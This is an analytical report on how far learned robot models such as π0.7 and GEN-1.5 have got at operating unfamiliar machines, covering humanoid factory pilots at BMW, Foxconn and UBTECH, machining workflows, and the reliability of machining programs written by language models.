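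Assembling a robot would also take much longer than cleaning a kitchen. The tasks in the RL Token paper lasted 30 to 120 seconds each, so 500 such operations would take between 4 and 17 hours. Fifteen minutes of memory covers between 7 and 30 of them. Factories already divide work among stations so that nobody has to remember the whole build, and the same arrangement would suit robots. Each station would still need to recognise a fault that an earlier one had passed on. Current models do not seem good at this kind of task. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) tested a range of models on tasks that depend on earlier experience and found their performance weak and uneven. One fault it identifies is that models fail to record what the outcome of an action revealed, such as that a screw turned freely and never gripped.

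## Operating a machine the robot was not trained on

The robot that learned to drive one screw with RL Token needed hours of demonstrations and about five hours of practice data. A workshop has hundreds of tools and machines, and teaching robots to use each one at that rate would use up much of the labour that the robots save. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence tried its new general model, π0.7, on household appliances for which the company had collected no demonstrations. In one test, the robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a small countertop oven with a pull-out basket. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and the experiments. Physical Intelligence's post for a wider audience, also titled *π0.7* (2026), adds a search of the training data for air fryers.

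### A prompt that covers how as well as what

π0.7 has about five billion parameters and the usual parts of a VLA, a vision-language backbone and an action generator. The company's earlier models received a short description of the task. The prompt for π0.7 can also contain:

- the next step in words, such as "open the fridge door"
- labels for speed, quality and mistakes
- the control mode, which sets whether the model outputs joint angles or positions of the gripper
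- subgoal images, which show what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later or at the end of the step

During training, the labels describe each recording. The speed label is its length in control steps, rounded to the nearest 500. People score its quality from 1 to 5 and mark the stretches where the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp. When the robot is operating, the engineers set the labels to what they want, which is quality 5, no mistakes, and a length shorter than that of about 85 per cent of the recordings of that task.

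The labels matter because π0.7 learns from poorer material than most VLAs do. Its training data includes failed and clumsy demonstrations, and attempts by earlier models working on their own. Ai and colleagues warn that ordinary training on such a mixture averages the different ways of doing a task. In terms of probabilities, a model without labels learns

p(a | o) = Σ p(m | o) p(a | o, m)

where o is what the robot senses, a is a movement, m is a set of labels, and the sum runs over all the labels that occur in the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of the recorded grasps at a handle slip off. Even an action generator that doesn't blend good grasps with bad ones will still pick a slipping grasp about 40 per cent of the time if it matches the data.

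A model trained with labels learns p(a | o, m) separately for each m, so the engineers can request the movements that go with "no mistake". The slips remain useful in training because they show the handle from awkward positions and often include a recovery. The labels mark the slip as a mistake but not the good grasp that follows, so the model can learn the recovery as a correct movement.

The team can also strengthen the effect of the labels. Training leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so the model can produce movements with or without them. The action generator produces each movement in five passes. In each pass it can compute one correction with the labels, g₁, and another without them, g₀, and then apply

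g₁ + β(g₁ − g₀)

with β between 1.3 and 2.2. This pushes the movement further in the direction in which good recordings differ from typical ones.

To test the labels, the team sorted its recordings of people operating a robot to fold laundry by quality and speed. It trained models on the best 30, 50, 80 and 100 per cent of the recordings, with and without labels. Models trained with labels kept improving as the team added poorer recordings, while models trained without labels could get worse. A company that uses this method can train on its failures instead of discarding them, but it has to pay people to label them.

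A separate image generator with 14 billion parameters produces the subgoal images. It takes the current camera views and a description of the next step in words, and draws the views that should result. An image shows details that a sentence leaves open, such as where the gripper should hold a handle. Because the generator has also learned from images and videos on the web, it can often draw an outcome that no robot in the training data has produced, and π0.7 then only has to find movements that lead to it. Generating each set of images takes a lot of computing power, using four data-centre processors for 1.25 seconds, and the robot gets a new set at least every four seconds.

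### Three attempts at the air fryer

Ai and colleagues give one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, placing it in the basket and closing the air fryer. The score does not cover setting a temperature or cooking anything.

Given only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job.

A person then coached the robot with one short instruction at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato". The robot did much better than it had without coaching, and much better than the company's earlier models, which generally couldn't follow the coaching. Subgoal images improved its score further. Coaching also worked on other kitchen jobs, such as toasting half a bagel, where the robot has to turn the oven's knob and fetch a plate from an overhead cabinet.

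In the last condition, a high-level policy like the one in MEM generated the instructions in place of a live coach. The team had fine-tuned this policy on several earlier coaching sessions. Over five tasks, the robot scored nearly as well as it had with a live coach, although nobody had steered its arms through any of them.

Ai and colleagues put success rates at 60 to 80 per cent on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, and often above 90 per cent on tasks in the training data.

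The coach supplied the order of the steps, but π0.7 already had to be able to carry out each one, so coaching can't teach a new movement. If a latch has to be pressed and twisted at the same time, "open the latch" helps only if the robot has learned something similar elsewhere. A live coach also checks some of the robot's work. A coach who sees that the basket has jammed can repeat the instruction, whereas the high-level policy has to recognise the jam from the examples in its coaching sessions.

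The wording of an instruction can matter as much as the model. In an interview in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a researcher named Shi describes an early air-fryer experiment that had a 5 per cent success rate. She says the rate rose to 95 per cent after the team spent about half an hour refining how it explained the task. This is an anecdote about an early test, and the 95 per cent is not a score for any of the three conditions. Still, it suggests that a low score may be due to a bad instruction, and that a high score may depend on someone having tried several instructions first.

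### Had it seen an air fryer before?

Physical Intelligence searched the training data at length to find out where the robot had learned about air fryers. It found two of its own recordings, made in a home, in which a robot closes an air fryer. It also found material in DROID, an open dataset recorded with Franka robot arms. The company argues that these recordings look quite different from what its mobile robot did, so the model must have combined pieces of what it had learned.

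The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* is more sceptical. It points out that in the DROID clip, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Together, the clip and the two closing episodes cover opening the appliance, putting something in and closing it. The remaining step, picking up an object, is among the most common things robots do in such data. All four scored steps therefore had a precedent, though not on the test robot or in one continuous recording.

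The failure of the bare instruction counts against the simplest version of this objection. If the model had stored the whole job, naming the job should have been enough. It could do the individual steps but needed someone to put them in order. But the instruction may have been too unlike the wording attached to the old recordings. Removing those recordings and retraining the model would be a more direct test.

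The closest experiment in the paper compared two models, one trained without the 20 per cent of the robot data with the most varied tasks and the other without a random 20 per cent. The first did much worse on short unseen tasks. Variety clearly helps, but the varied data is also the most likely to contain close precedents, so both explanations predict this result.

A different test in the paper is better evidence of recombination. The team asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, having collected examples of the opposite task but none of this one. Copying the closest example would move the food the wrong way. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models, but only with the subgoal images. It also did better than they did when the team asked it to put dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the dish container.

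Ai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can say for certain which tasks are new to a model with so much data. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that users benefit either way. Air-fryer users would benefit, but someone choosing a robot for an unusual machine needs to know how much the result depended on similar examples in the data, which came mainly from kitchens, laundries and laboratories and may include nothing like an industrial press. The air-fryer result shows that a robot can reuse steps recorded on other robots and in other rooms, but it is weak evidence that the robot could work a machine whose controls resemble nothing in its data.

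### The espresso machine

π0.7 can also make espresso with a professional machine without any fine-tuning, but in this case its training data contained plenty of examples. Many came from an earlier model, π∗0.6, which Physical Intelligence had specialised using Recap, its method for training a whole VLA from experience. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the task. The robot takes the portafilter (the handled metal basket that holds the coffee), grinds beans into it, presses the grounds down, locks it into the machine, brings a cup, runs a double shot and serves it. An attempt counts as a success if the robot finishes within 200 seconds without a serious mistake, such as spilling the coffee.

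A failure in such a long task often has an early cause. If the robot grasps the portafilter at a bad angle, it may fail to insert it many seconds later. Recap locates the mistake with a value function, a network that estimates how much longer the task will take. The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. The value V(o) of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left, or much lower if failure looks likely. The advantage of an action compares the estimates before and after it:

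A = (r₁ + … + r_N) + V(o_after) − V(o_before)

where r₁ to r_N are the rewards for the N steps in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value function expects 6,000 more steps before the robot reaches for the portafilter. The grasp takes 50 steps. After a good grasp it expects 5,900 more steps, so the advantage is −50 − 5,900 + 6,000 = 50. After a crooked one it expects 6,400, and the advantage is −450. The penalty falls on the grasp, even though the robot has not yet tried to insert anything.

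Recap then labels each action in the data "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. It trains the VLA on all of the labeled data, and when the robot is at work it always receives the positive label. This is the same idea as the quality labels in π0.7, except that a network grades the actions. During some attempts, operators also take over to correct large mistakes, and Recap labels all of their corrections positive.

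The practice more than doubled the number of espressos the robot made per hour, compared with a version trained on demonstrations, and raised its success rate above 90 per cent. The sources differ on how much the success rate improved. Amin and colleagues write that failures fell by about half or more; a halving would mean the success rate started at about 80 per cent. Physical Intelligence's accompanying post, *π∗0.6* (2025), states that the success rate more than doubled, which would mean it started below 50 per cent. The paper also reports 13 hours of continuous espresso making, while the post gives the hours as 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, a span of 18 hours.

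This practice required a lot of human work. In each of two rounds on a box-folding task, the robot made 600 attempts on its own and 360 in which an operator could step in. People also judged the outcomes and reset the scene.

Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on recordings from this practice, along with much other data, and it matched the specialists on espresso, laundry and boxes. It completed more tasks per hour than they did on boxes and the hardest laundry item. A version trained without recordings of earlier models at work did worse on every task. "Without fine-tuning" therefore means that π0.7 had no further training for espresso, but other models had practised it extensively beforehand. This approach would let a robot builder teach hundreds of operations to one model, though each difficult operation might still need its own period of practice.

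### Moving a skill to different arms

A robot factory would also benefit from skills that transfer between robots. Demonstrations are much easier to collect on light, cheap arms than on heavy industrial ones, which are hard to steer precisely. Ai and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with shirt folding. They had collected most of their folding data on a pair of small arms and none on a pair of UR5e arms, an industrial model. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and receive 20 commands a second instead of 50.

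The robot started with a T-shirt lying flat and had to make three folds. Each fold scored a point if the edge landed within five inches of the intended line, and the finished shirt could score up to three more for neatness. Only a full score of six counted as success. With subgoal images, π0.7 succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts and scored 85.6 per cent of the available points.

For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators steered the same UR5e arms. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation but had never folded a shirt on this robot, and they got no practice first. They succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and earned 90.9 per cent of the points. Each made three attempts, and with only 30 attempts in total, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 63 to 90 per cent. The model and the operators were therefore in the same range, but a difference of ten percentage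 points could easily go undetected. The operators would probably also have improved after a few more shirts.

The robot changed its movements to suit the new arms. On the small arms, operators usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits them better. In another test, the small robot had needed one arm to hold a bag open while the other put a shirt in. A single UR5e arm, which reaches higher, dropped the shirt in from above.

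A tolerance of five inches is much looser than the millimetre the screwdriver needed. Cloth also gives way when a gripper is slightly out of position, whereas a rigid part may jam. The result makes it plausible that a robot could learn a job's general movements on a cheap arm and use them on an industrial one. Precise insertion would probably need more practice on the new arm, since small errors depend on each arm's gripper, joints and cameras.

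### Telling a robot and showing it

Some movements are easier to show than to coach in words. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, a company post from August 2026, describes a model that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration. A person performs the task with a pair of handheld grippers that record images and movements, or supplies a recording from a robot. The 3- to 12-second recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. The model then controls the robot as though continuing the recording, and its parameters do not change.

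The average success rate was 59 per cent over ten short tasks, including opening a zip, twisting the lid off a jar and taking money out of a wallet. The average rose to 83 per cent with five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations) and ten small updates to the model's parameters. Generalist calls the tasks simple and the success rates modest, and says that skills from a single demonstration are more brittle than those from fine-tuning.

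Generalist's robot may also have seen similar tasks in training. Generalist says it did not deliberately include the test tasks in the training data. In one case, the robot used a dustpan to lift a block into a bowl after seeing only a brush. Generalist searched descriptions of almost 1.9 million training scenes for a precedent and found nothing very similar. Such a search can miss a relevant scene that was poorly described, just as Physical Intelligence nearly missed the air-fryer episodes.

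The 59 per cent can't be compared directly with the 60 to 80 per cent for π0.7 on unseen tasks, because the tasks, robots and scoring rules differ. The methods suit different problems. A demonstration shows the robot a movement, such as how to press two Lego bricks together, but the demonstration and what the robot is currently seeing must fit into 30 seconds in total. Coaching can guide a robot through a job of several minutes if it can already do each step. To teach a robot to use an unfamiliar machine, someone might demonstrate how to work an unusual latch and then talk the robot through the procedure.

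Generalist has taken a step towards this by placing two recordings in the memory, one of opening a pencil pouch and one of taking out money. The robot did both tasks in a single run and generated the movements between them. But longer sequences would usually fail at these success rates. If each step worked 59 per cent of the time, five independent steps without retries would all work in about 7 per cent of attempts. At 83 per cent per step, they would all work in about 39 per cent.

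Quick teaching could still save a lot of labour. Recording five minutes for each of 500 operations would take about 42 hours, compared with 10,000 hours at 20 hours per operation. But these robots would then fail about one time in five on simple tasks, and a factory needs them to fail much less than once in a hundred. The fast methods replace the early hours of teaching, but the practice, supervision and inspection needed to make a skill reliable would still take time, and may account for most of the total.

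### Outside the developer's laboratory

The scores for π0.7 and GEN-1.5 come from the companies that built them. humanoid.guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that Generalist's announcement included no independent validation. Developers choose the tasks, know how their robot tends to behave and can reword an instruction until it works, so other people may get lower scores even if the developers reported theirs honestly.

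Outside testing is difficult because a general-purpose model should work on many tasks in many places, while a conventional benchmark fixes both. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) spread the testing across seven academic institutions that all use the DROID project's robot setup. Evaluators there made more than 600 pairwise comparisons of seven general-purpose policies on real robots. The team found that this ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at one central site.

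Seven policies make 21 pairs, so trials spread evenly would give each pair about 29. A policy would have to win about 21 of those before chance became an unlikely explanation, although a ranking can also draw on indirect comparisons through other policies. A ranking also doesn't show whether the winner is good enough to use, since a policy that succeeds at one job in ten can come first if its rivals succeed at one in twenty. The RoboArena results date from June 2025, before π0.7 and GEN-1.5. Because the tests share a robot setup, they can't show how well skills transfer to other arms.

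The PhAIL test gives an absolute measure of performance at bin picking, and a fine-tuned π0.5 reached 5 per cent of the human rate on it. That figure is out of date as an estimate for π0.7, which is two generations newer, but the same kind of test would measure how much work π0.7 does in an hour.

In a post that Physical Intelligence published, a partner company reports that each generation from π0 to π0.6 clearly improved speed and reliability at its customers' sites. It also mentions less fatigue among its remote staff, which suggests that people were still helping the robots from a distance. A useful account of such a deployment would include how often staff stepped in, because a customer may not be able to tell a robot that finishes every job with occasional help from one that needs none.

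Outside evaluators also have to decide who writes the instructions. If half an hour of rewording can raise a success rate from 5 to 95 per cent, an evaluator who types the first sentence that comes to mind may record a failure where the developer would record a success. The developer's score shows what the robot can do with expert help, while the evaluator's is closer to what a mechanic would get on the first day with a new machine. To be fair, evaluators could report both scores and the time people spent on the wording, since that time also counts towards the human hours per robot.

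## Working with production machines in a factory

In 2025, a humanoid made by the Californian company Figure loaded sheet metal into a welding station at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The job was much narrower than the kitchen tests of π0.7, but the robot did it for months on a working production line. The job is close to machine tending, which means loading, starting, unloading and watching a production machine. Factories make many robot parts on such machines. Someone has to set up the machine first, which takes different skills from tending it.

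### Sheet metal at Spartanburg

The robot, Figure 02, took three parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, a frame that holds parts in position for welding. Conventional robot arms with six joints then welded the parts and passed them to the main line. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. BMW Group says the deployment lasted ten months and repeats some of Figure's numbers, but not those that would show how well the robot worked.

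| Measure | Value | Also in BMW's account? |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | over 1,250 hours | yes |
| Parts loaded | over 90,000 | yes |
| Steps walked | about 1.2 million | yes |
| Cycle time | required: 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | no |
| Loads with all three parts correct | target: over 99% per shift | no |
| Human interventions | target: none per shift | no |
| Placement tolerance | 5 millimetres | no, only "millimetre precision" |
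| Most frequent hardware failure | forearm | no |

Figure gives requirements or targets for cycle time, accuracy and interventions, but not the values the robot achieved. It mentions "every intervention logged", which suggests that there were some interventions.

The published totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per load, 90,000 parts make 30,000 loads, or one for each of the 30,000 cars that the robot "contributed to". Over 1,250 hours, that averages one load every 150 seconds, much slower than the required 84 seconds. But the robot may have spent much of that time waiting for a stopped line or an occupied fixture, so we can't tell from the totals whether it met the requirement.

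The accuracy target is also less strict than it looks. A robot that loads the fixture every 84 seconds completes about 430 loads in a ten-hour shift, so 99 per cent accuracy allows about four bad loads. To finish the shift without human intervention, the robot would have to notice and correct all four itself.

According to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025), two robots took part. The running time comes to 125 ten-hour shifts, or 25 working weeks. If one robot worked at a time, this is consistent with the six months of daily running that Figure mentions. Installation and testing presumably took up the rest of the 11 months.

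The forearm failed more often than any other part because it packed three joints into a small space that was hard to cool. It also contained a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, with cables that flexed as the wrist moved. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed the board and the moving cables, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. This weakness showed up within a few months of work on one line, but could easily have gone unnoticed in a short demonstration.

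BMW's account helps confirm that the robot did the work, although its numbers may come from the same logs as Figure's. BMW Group reports that movements trained in the laboratory transferred to stable shift work faster than it expected, and that the pilot had "measurable added value", but it doesn't give the measurement. The setting was favourable. BMW chose the body shop because it was already highly automated and its staff were used to new machines, and the company had tested Figure 02 at the plant before.

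Figure has since retired Figure 02, and its successor, Figure 03, has a different job at Spartanburg. Weber (2026), in *Humanoids Take on New Role at BMW's U.S. Assembly Plant*, dates the announcement of the new job to June 2026. According to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Figure 03 will pick unsorted parts out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. The robot has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, which should help it handle parts that lie at odd angles. Neither company has published results from this job. BMW also planned to pilot AEON, Hexagon's wheeled humanoid, at its Leipzig plant from summer 2026 to assemble high-voltage batteries and make components.

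### Servers in Houston

Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer also called Hon Hai, has put humanoids to work in Texas, where it builds servers for the chip designer NVIDIA. In March 2026, Foxconn engineer Wei-Jiun Lee said that "fewer than 10" would start on a server line in Houston in mid-April. *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026) reports that the robots move on wheels and that Foxconn showed them transferring parts, fastening screws and handling materials. Lee had no timeline for harder tasks.

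By 30 October the number had passed ten, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Foxconn working on new tie-up with OpenAI, says no AI bubble* (2026). A Foxconn subsidiary had also introduced two wheeled models, one that lifts things vertically and one that bends at the waist for assembly, loading and unloading. The company plans to use humanoids outside Texas too, but it has not published how fast they work, how often they fail or how often people help them.

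Foxconn and NVIDIA have been more open about a different project. In October 2026, as Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) reported, they announced that robots had improved critical steps in assembling NVIDIA's GB300 server racks. These were specialised robots, and nothing in the reports identifies them as the Houston humanoids. ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* ("Machines that make machines") gives results for two jobs on the trays that NVIDIA uses to test its systems before delivery:

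| Job | Success rate | Time | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a busbar (a metal bar that carries power) and screw it down at 16 points | over 95% | 160 seconds | 99.5%, 124 seconds |
| Plug in four cables | 90–95% | 40 seconds per cable | 72 seconds for all four |

These results are much better documented than most factory results because they include both the target and the achieved value. If every busbar failure were due to a screw, and the screws failed independently, each screw would succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time. The RL Token robot succeeded 65 per cent of the time on its M3 screw. The comparison is loose because the screws and robots differ, but it shows how much purpose-built equipment can help. World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光* lists 3D-printed fingers that adapt to the part, precise force sensors, and software that locates small connectors among reflective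 surfaces.

Cable handling is further from its target. At 40 seconds each, four cables take 160 seconds, more than twice the time allowed. If the success rate applies to each cable separately, the robot gets all four right only 66 to 81 per cent of the time. ServerNews reports that NVIDIA does not consider the technology ready for mass use, partly because of problems coordinating the robots as they plug in connectors.

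### Half as productive as a worker

UBTECH, a humanoid robot maker in Shenzhen, provides the most direct comparison with human workers. Its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Walker S2 is 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026), which reprinted the interview, adds that a person has to change the robot's hands between tasks. A company has little reason to understate its robot's productivity, so 50 per cent is probably a fair upper limit for that model, though Tam didn't explain how UBTECH measured productivity.

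It was still an improvement on an earlier model, the Walker S Lite, which Huanqiu reports reached only about 20 per cent of human efficiency in a 21-day trial at a Zeekr car factory in 2024. The next model, the Walker S1, doubled its own efficiency at a BYD plant, but without a starting value this can't be compared with the other figures. UBTECH aims to reach 80 per cent of human efficiency by 2027.

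UBTECH released its latest model, the Walker S3, in December 2026 without a productivity figure. Gasgoo's *UBTECH Unveils New-Generation Walker S3, Edge Computing Power Reaches 2,070 TOPS* (2026) reports five to six times the computing power of its predecessor and a claimed 46 per cent improvement in recognition accuracy, but notes that the robot is still unproven on customers' production lines. The S3 has half as many screws as the S2 and a third as many wire harnesses, which UBTECH says makes assembly 40 per cent less complex. Using fewer such parts can reduce the human hours needed to build each robot, even if robots become no more capable.

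Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, argues in The Irish Times that 80 per cent of a worker's productivity might be enough, since robots don't need breaks or holidays. Even a robot that is 40 per cent as productive could do as much in 20 hours as a worker does in eight. But longer hours only make up for slower work on jobs that can wait, such as moving boxes overnight. On a line that needs a load every 84 seconds, a robot that takes 168 seconds halves the output of every station after it. The factory would need two robots side by side, if the station has room for both.

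The number of robots ordered is weak evidence of how useful they are. UBTECH says that it delivered 500 factory humanoids in 2025 and aimed to produce 10,000 by the end of 2026. UBTECH's Tam said that manufacturers order them to avoid falling behind competitors, and Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis said that most humanoids deployed in China are in government-sponsored research centres. MERICS's *UBTech* concludes, from UBTECH's statement, that humanoids are still in early prototyping.

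### Making one part on a mill

Loading a welding fixture is a small part of what people do with production machines. A computer-controlled mill, which cuts metal with a spinning tool, makes many of the housings and brackets inside a robot. An aluminium housing for an elbow joint, for example, has a round hole, or bore, for a bearing. The bore must measure between 40.000 and 40.025 millimetres across, a common tolerance for a bearing of this size. That range of 0.025 millimetres is 1/200 of the 5 millimetres at Spartanburg.

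The machinist starts with stock, a block of the right alloy slightly larger than the finished part. Two aluminium alloys can look the same but differ greatly in strength, so the machinist relies on labels and records more than on sight. Once someone has specified the stock, automated stores can fetch a bar and automated saws can cut it to length.

While a machine cuts a part, a vice or fixture has to hold the part against the force of the cutter. If a vice grips a thin-walled housing too tightly, the walls bend, and a bore that was cut round becomes oval when the vice opens. A metal chip 0.1 millimetres thick under one end is enough to tilt the whole part. Powered vices and standard pallets make clamping repeatable, but someone first has to decide where to grip the part and how to hold it when it is turned over to cut the other side.

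**Setting tools and offsets.** The machinist puts each cutter in a holder and measures how far it sticks out. The machine also needs the location of the part. To bring the tip of the tool to height z in the program, it moves the end of the spindle to

Z = W + z + L

where W is the height of the part's zero point and L is the recorded length of the tool. If a tool is 2 millimetres longer than its recorded length, it cuts 2 millimetres too deep everywhere. Touch probes and laser gauges can measure both values automatically, provided that the right tool is in the right slot.

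**Writing or checking the program.** Software for computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) calculates the tool's path from a 3D model, and a programmer chooses the tools, the order of cuts and the speeds. The spindle speed in turns per minute is

n = 1000v / (πD)

where v is the cutting speed in metres per minute and D is the cutter's diameter in millimetres. A 10-millimetre cutter at 300 metres per minute, a reasonable speed for aluminium, turns about 9,550 times a minute. For steel, 100 metres per minute might be reasonable, so a program with the wrong material setting could run three times too fast and ruin the cutter.

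Machinists usually run the program slowly for the first part, with a hand near the stop button, and check the gap between tool and clamp before each new cut. After that, the machine repeats the program by itself.

**Clearing chips.** Coolant and conveyors remove most of the cut metal, but long, stringy chips can wrap around the tool or pack into the bore. Someone then has to stop the machine and pull them out. Changing the cutting speed or the tool's path may keep the problem from happening again.

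A worn cutter leaves a rougher surface, makes a different sound and draws more power. Machines can count a tool's hours of use, measure the load on the spindle and check for a broken tip. They are worse at identifying why the load has risen, because a hard patch in the metal or a loose part could also raise it.

**Measuring.** A bore gauge or an automatic measuring machine checks the diameter. The housing must also be at the right temperature, because aluminium expands by about 23 millionths of its length per degree. A housing 10 degrees too warm measures about 0.009 millimetres too wide, more than a third of the tolerance.

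**Correcting.** Suppose the bore measures 39.990 millimetres. To bring it to the middle of the range, the machinist reduces the recorded radius of the cutter by about 0.011 millimetres. The machine then moves the cutter outward by that amount, and another pass fixes the part. Software can do this arithmetic too. But if the bore was small because the part was hot or badly clamped, the same correction will make the next bore too large, which further cutting can't fix.

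Fixed automation already covers more of these steps than learned robots do:

| Step | Fixed automation | Closest result from a learned robot | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | stores, saws | picking up a named object | specifying the alloy and size |
| Clamping | powered vices, pallets | loading sheet metal; driving a screw | designing the set-up |
| Tools and offsets | tool changers, probes | no close match | choosing and assembling tools |
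| Program | CAM software | none; this is a software task | planning and checking the cuts |
| Running | the machine itself | operating kitchen appliances | supervising the first part |
| Chips | coolant, conveyors | wiping kitchen surfaces | removing tangles |
| Wear | load monitors, tool counters | no close match | finding the cause |
| Measuring | probes, measuring machines | visual inspection of car parts | checking doubtful results |
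| Correcting | automatic offset changes | no close match | deciding what went wrong |

Huanqiu reports that the Walker S1 checks car logos and headlights with over 99 per cent accuracy. That is useful, but a camera can't determine whether a bore is 0.01 millimetres too small.

Loading is probably the first of these jobs that robots with learned skills could take over, because the fixture can position the part precisely. If the robot sets a block down within a few millimetres of the right place, angled guides and a powered vice can pull it against the stops. The robot would still need to check that no chip is trapped underneath and that the block is seated straight.

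How much labour this saves depends on the batch size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that setting up the mill takes three hours and that loading and unloading take two minutes per part. In a batch of 1,000 housings, set-up is only 8 per cent of the human work, so a robot that only loads and unloads would do the other 92 per cent. In a batch of ten, set-up is 90 per cent. A factory that makes thousands of identical robots could therefore save a lot of labour with a robot that can't set up a machine, while a workshop making a few replacement parts for an old model would save very little.

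### Programs written by language models

A language model could take over some of the programming, since a machining program is text. Most mills use a language called G-code, in which the line `G1 Z-5 F200` moves the tool in a straight line to 5 millimetres below zero at 200 millimetres per minute. Without the minus sign, the tool stops 5 millimetres above the part and cuts nothing. If the program has `G0` instead of `G1`, the tool plunges into the metal at full speed.

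Some errors are easy to catch. The machine's controller rejects commands it can't read, but a valid command can mean different things on different machines. For example, some controllers read `X10`, without a decimal point, as 10 thousandths of a millimetre. Simulation software can find collisions and compare the simulated part with the design, and a language model can use the results to rewrite the program and try again.

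Other errors appear only when the machine cuts real metal. A simulator may show a perfect housing even though the real cutter would vibrate and leave ridges in the bore. The simulator also relies on an accurate description of the set-up. If a clamp is 10 millimetres from its simulated position, a program can pass every check and still drive the tool into the clamp. A robot with cameras could help by comparing the real clamp with the simulated one before the first cut.

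An error rate for AI-written programs means little unless it is clear whether it refers to commands or whole programs. If 99.9 per cent of commands are right and the errors are independent, a program of 200 commands has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. In a convincing test, researchers would cut and measure the parts, then report how many whole programs were correct and how long people spent on corrections. They would include parts that need more than one clamping position, because many program errors come from losing track of where the part is after someone turns it over.

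For most parts, it makes more sense to have the language model choose the operations and let CAM software calculate the coordinates. CAM software already turns 3D models into thousands of lines of code, and it won't misplace a decimal point. The language model could read the drawing, suggest tools and explain its choices to a machinist. It could still suggest a poor order of cuts, but a machinist can review ten decisions much faster than thousands of coordinates.

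### A fixed arm or a humanoid

When a machine makes the same part for months, a conventional arm is usually the better way to load it. The arm is bolted to the floor, so its position relative to the machine barely changes. It runs on mains power, doesn't have to balance, and can repeat a movement to within a small fraction of a millimetre. It also has about six joints, compared with 51 degrees of freedom in the Walker S3, and each additional joint can wear out or add to the error at the gripper.

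Based on Figure's totals, its robot took about 40 steps and walked around 11 metres per load to move parts from a rack to a fixture. An arm within reach of the rack would not have to travel at all. Foxconn's humanoids and AEON have wheels, so they don't have to balance on a flat floor, but they still have to carry their own power and find their position each time they stop.

A general-purpose robot has the advantage when jobs are short or change often. In an invented example, engineers need 400 hours to design and install an arm for one job, while a general-purpose robot needs 40 hours of teaching. The general-purpose robot also needs five minutes of human help in 2 per cent of its cycles, an average of six seconds per cycle. Ignoring repairs, the arm requires less human work only after 216,000 cycles. At 240 loads a shift, the average at Spartanburg, that would take 900 shifts, or about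 three and a half years of weekdays. Many car models stay in production longer than that, but server designs change faster. NVIDIA uses adaptable robots on its test trays because volumes are small and the design changes too often to justify a fixed line, according to ServerNews.

Robots that aren't humanoid can also adapt. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reports that the start-up Skild AI is supplying a general-purpose model for robots on Foxconn's Houston lines, because conventional robots need extensive engineering for each new process. According to NVIDIA, these robots are dual-arm manipulators doing high-precision assembly. They keep a stable base and replace much of the programming with learning. They may be the humanoid's strongest competitor in a factory, since most of the flexibility comes from the model rather than the body.

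Unlike a fixed pair of arms, a humanoid can load one mill, walk to the next and fetch a missing tool on the way, in a workshop where nobody has rearranged the machines for automation. This would be most useful where each machine needs attention for only a few minutes an hour, because an arm at every machine would stand idle most of the time. But the robot has to do several of those jobs without help, which the Walker S2 can't do as long as a person has to change its hands.

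## Servicing other robots

Factory robots wear out, and if people do every repair, a growing fleet needs more technicians. In April 2026, Generalist published a video of robot arms servicing robot vacuum cleaners more than 200 times in a row. The arms ran GEN-1, the predecessor of the company's GEN-1.5, and Generalist reports a 99 per cent success rate. This is a rare example of a learned policy servicing other robots, but the job was routine maintenance on small household machines.

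### The vacuum job

Generalist has shown the job on video but hasn't published a list of the steps. In *Inside The $440 Million Startup Building The Brain For Physical AI*, a video profile of the company, a team member describes two of them. The robot pulls the cleaning pads off the vacuum, judging how much force to use. It also flips the vacuum over with both hands, spinning it around as it does so.

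Generalist compared three models on this job and two others:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | Run without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% | over 200 |
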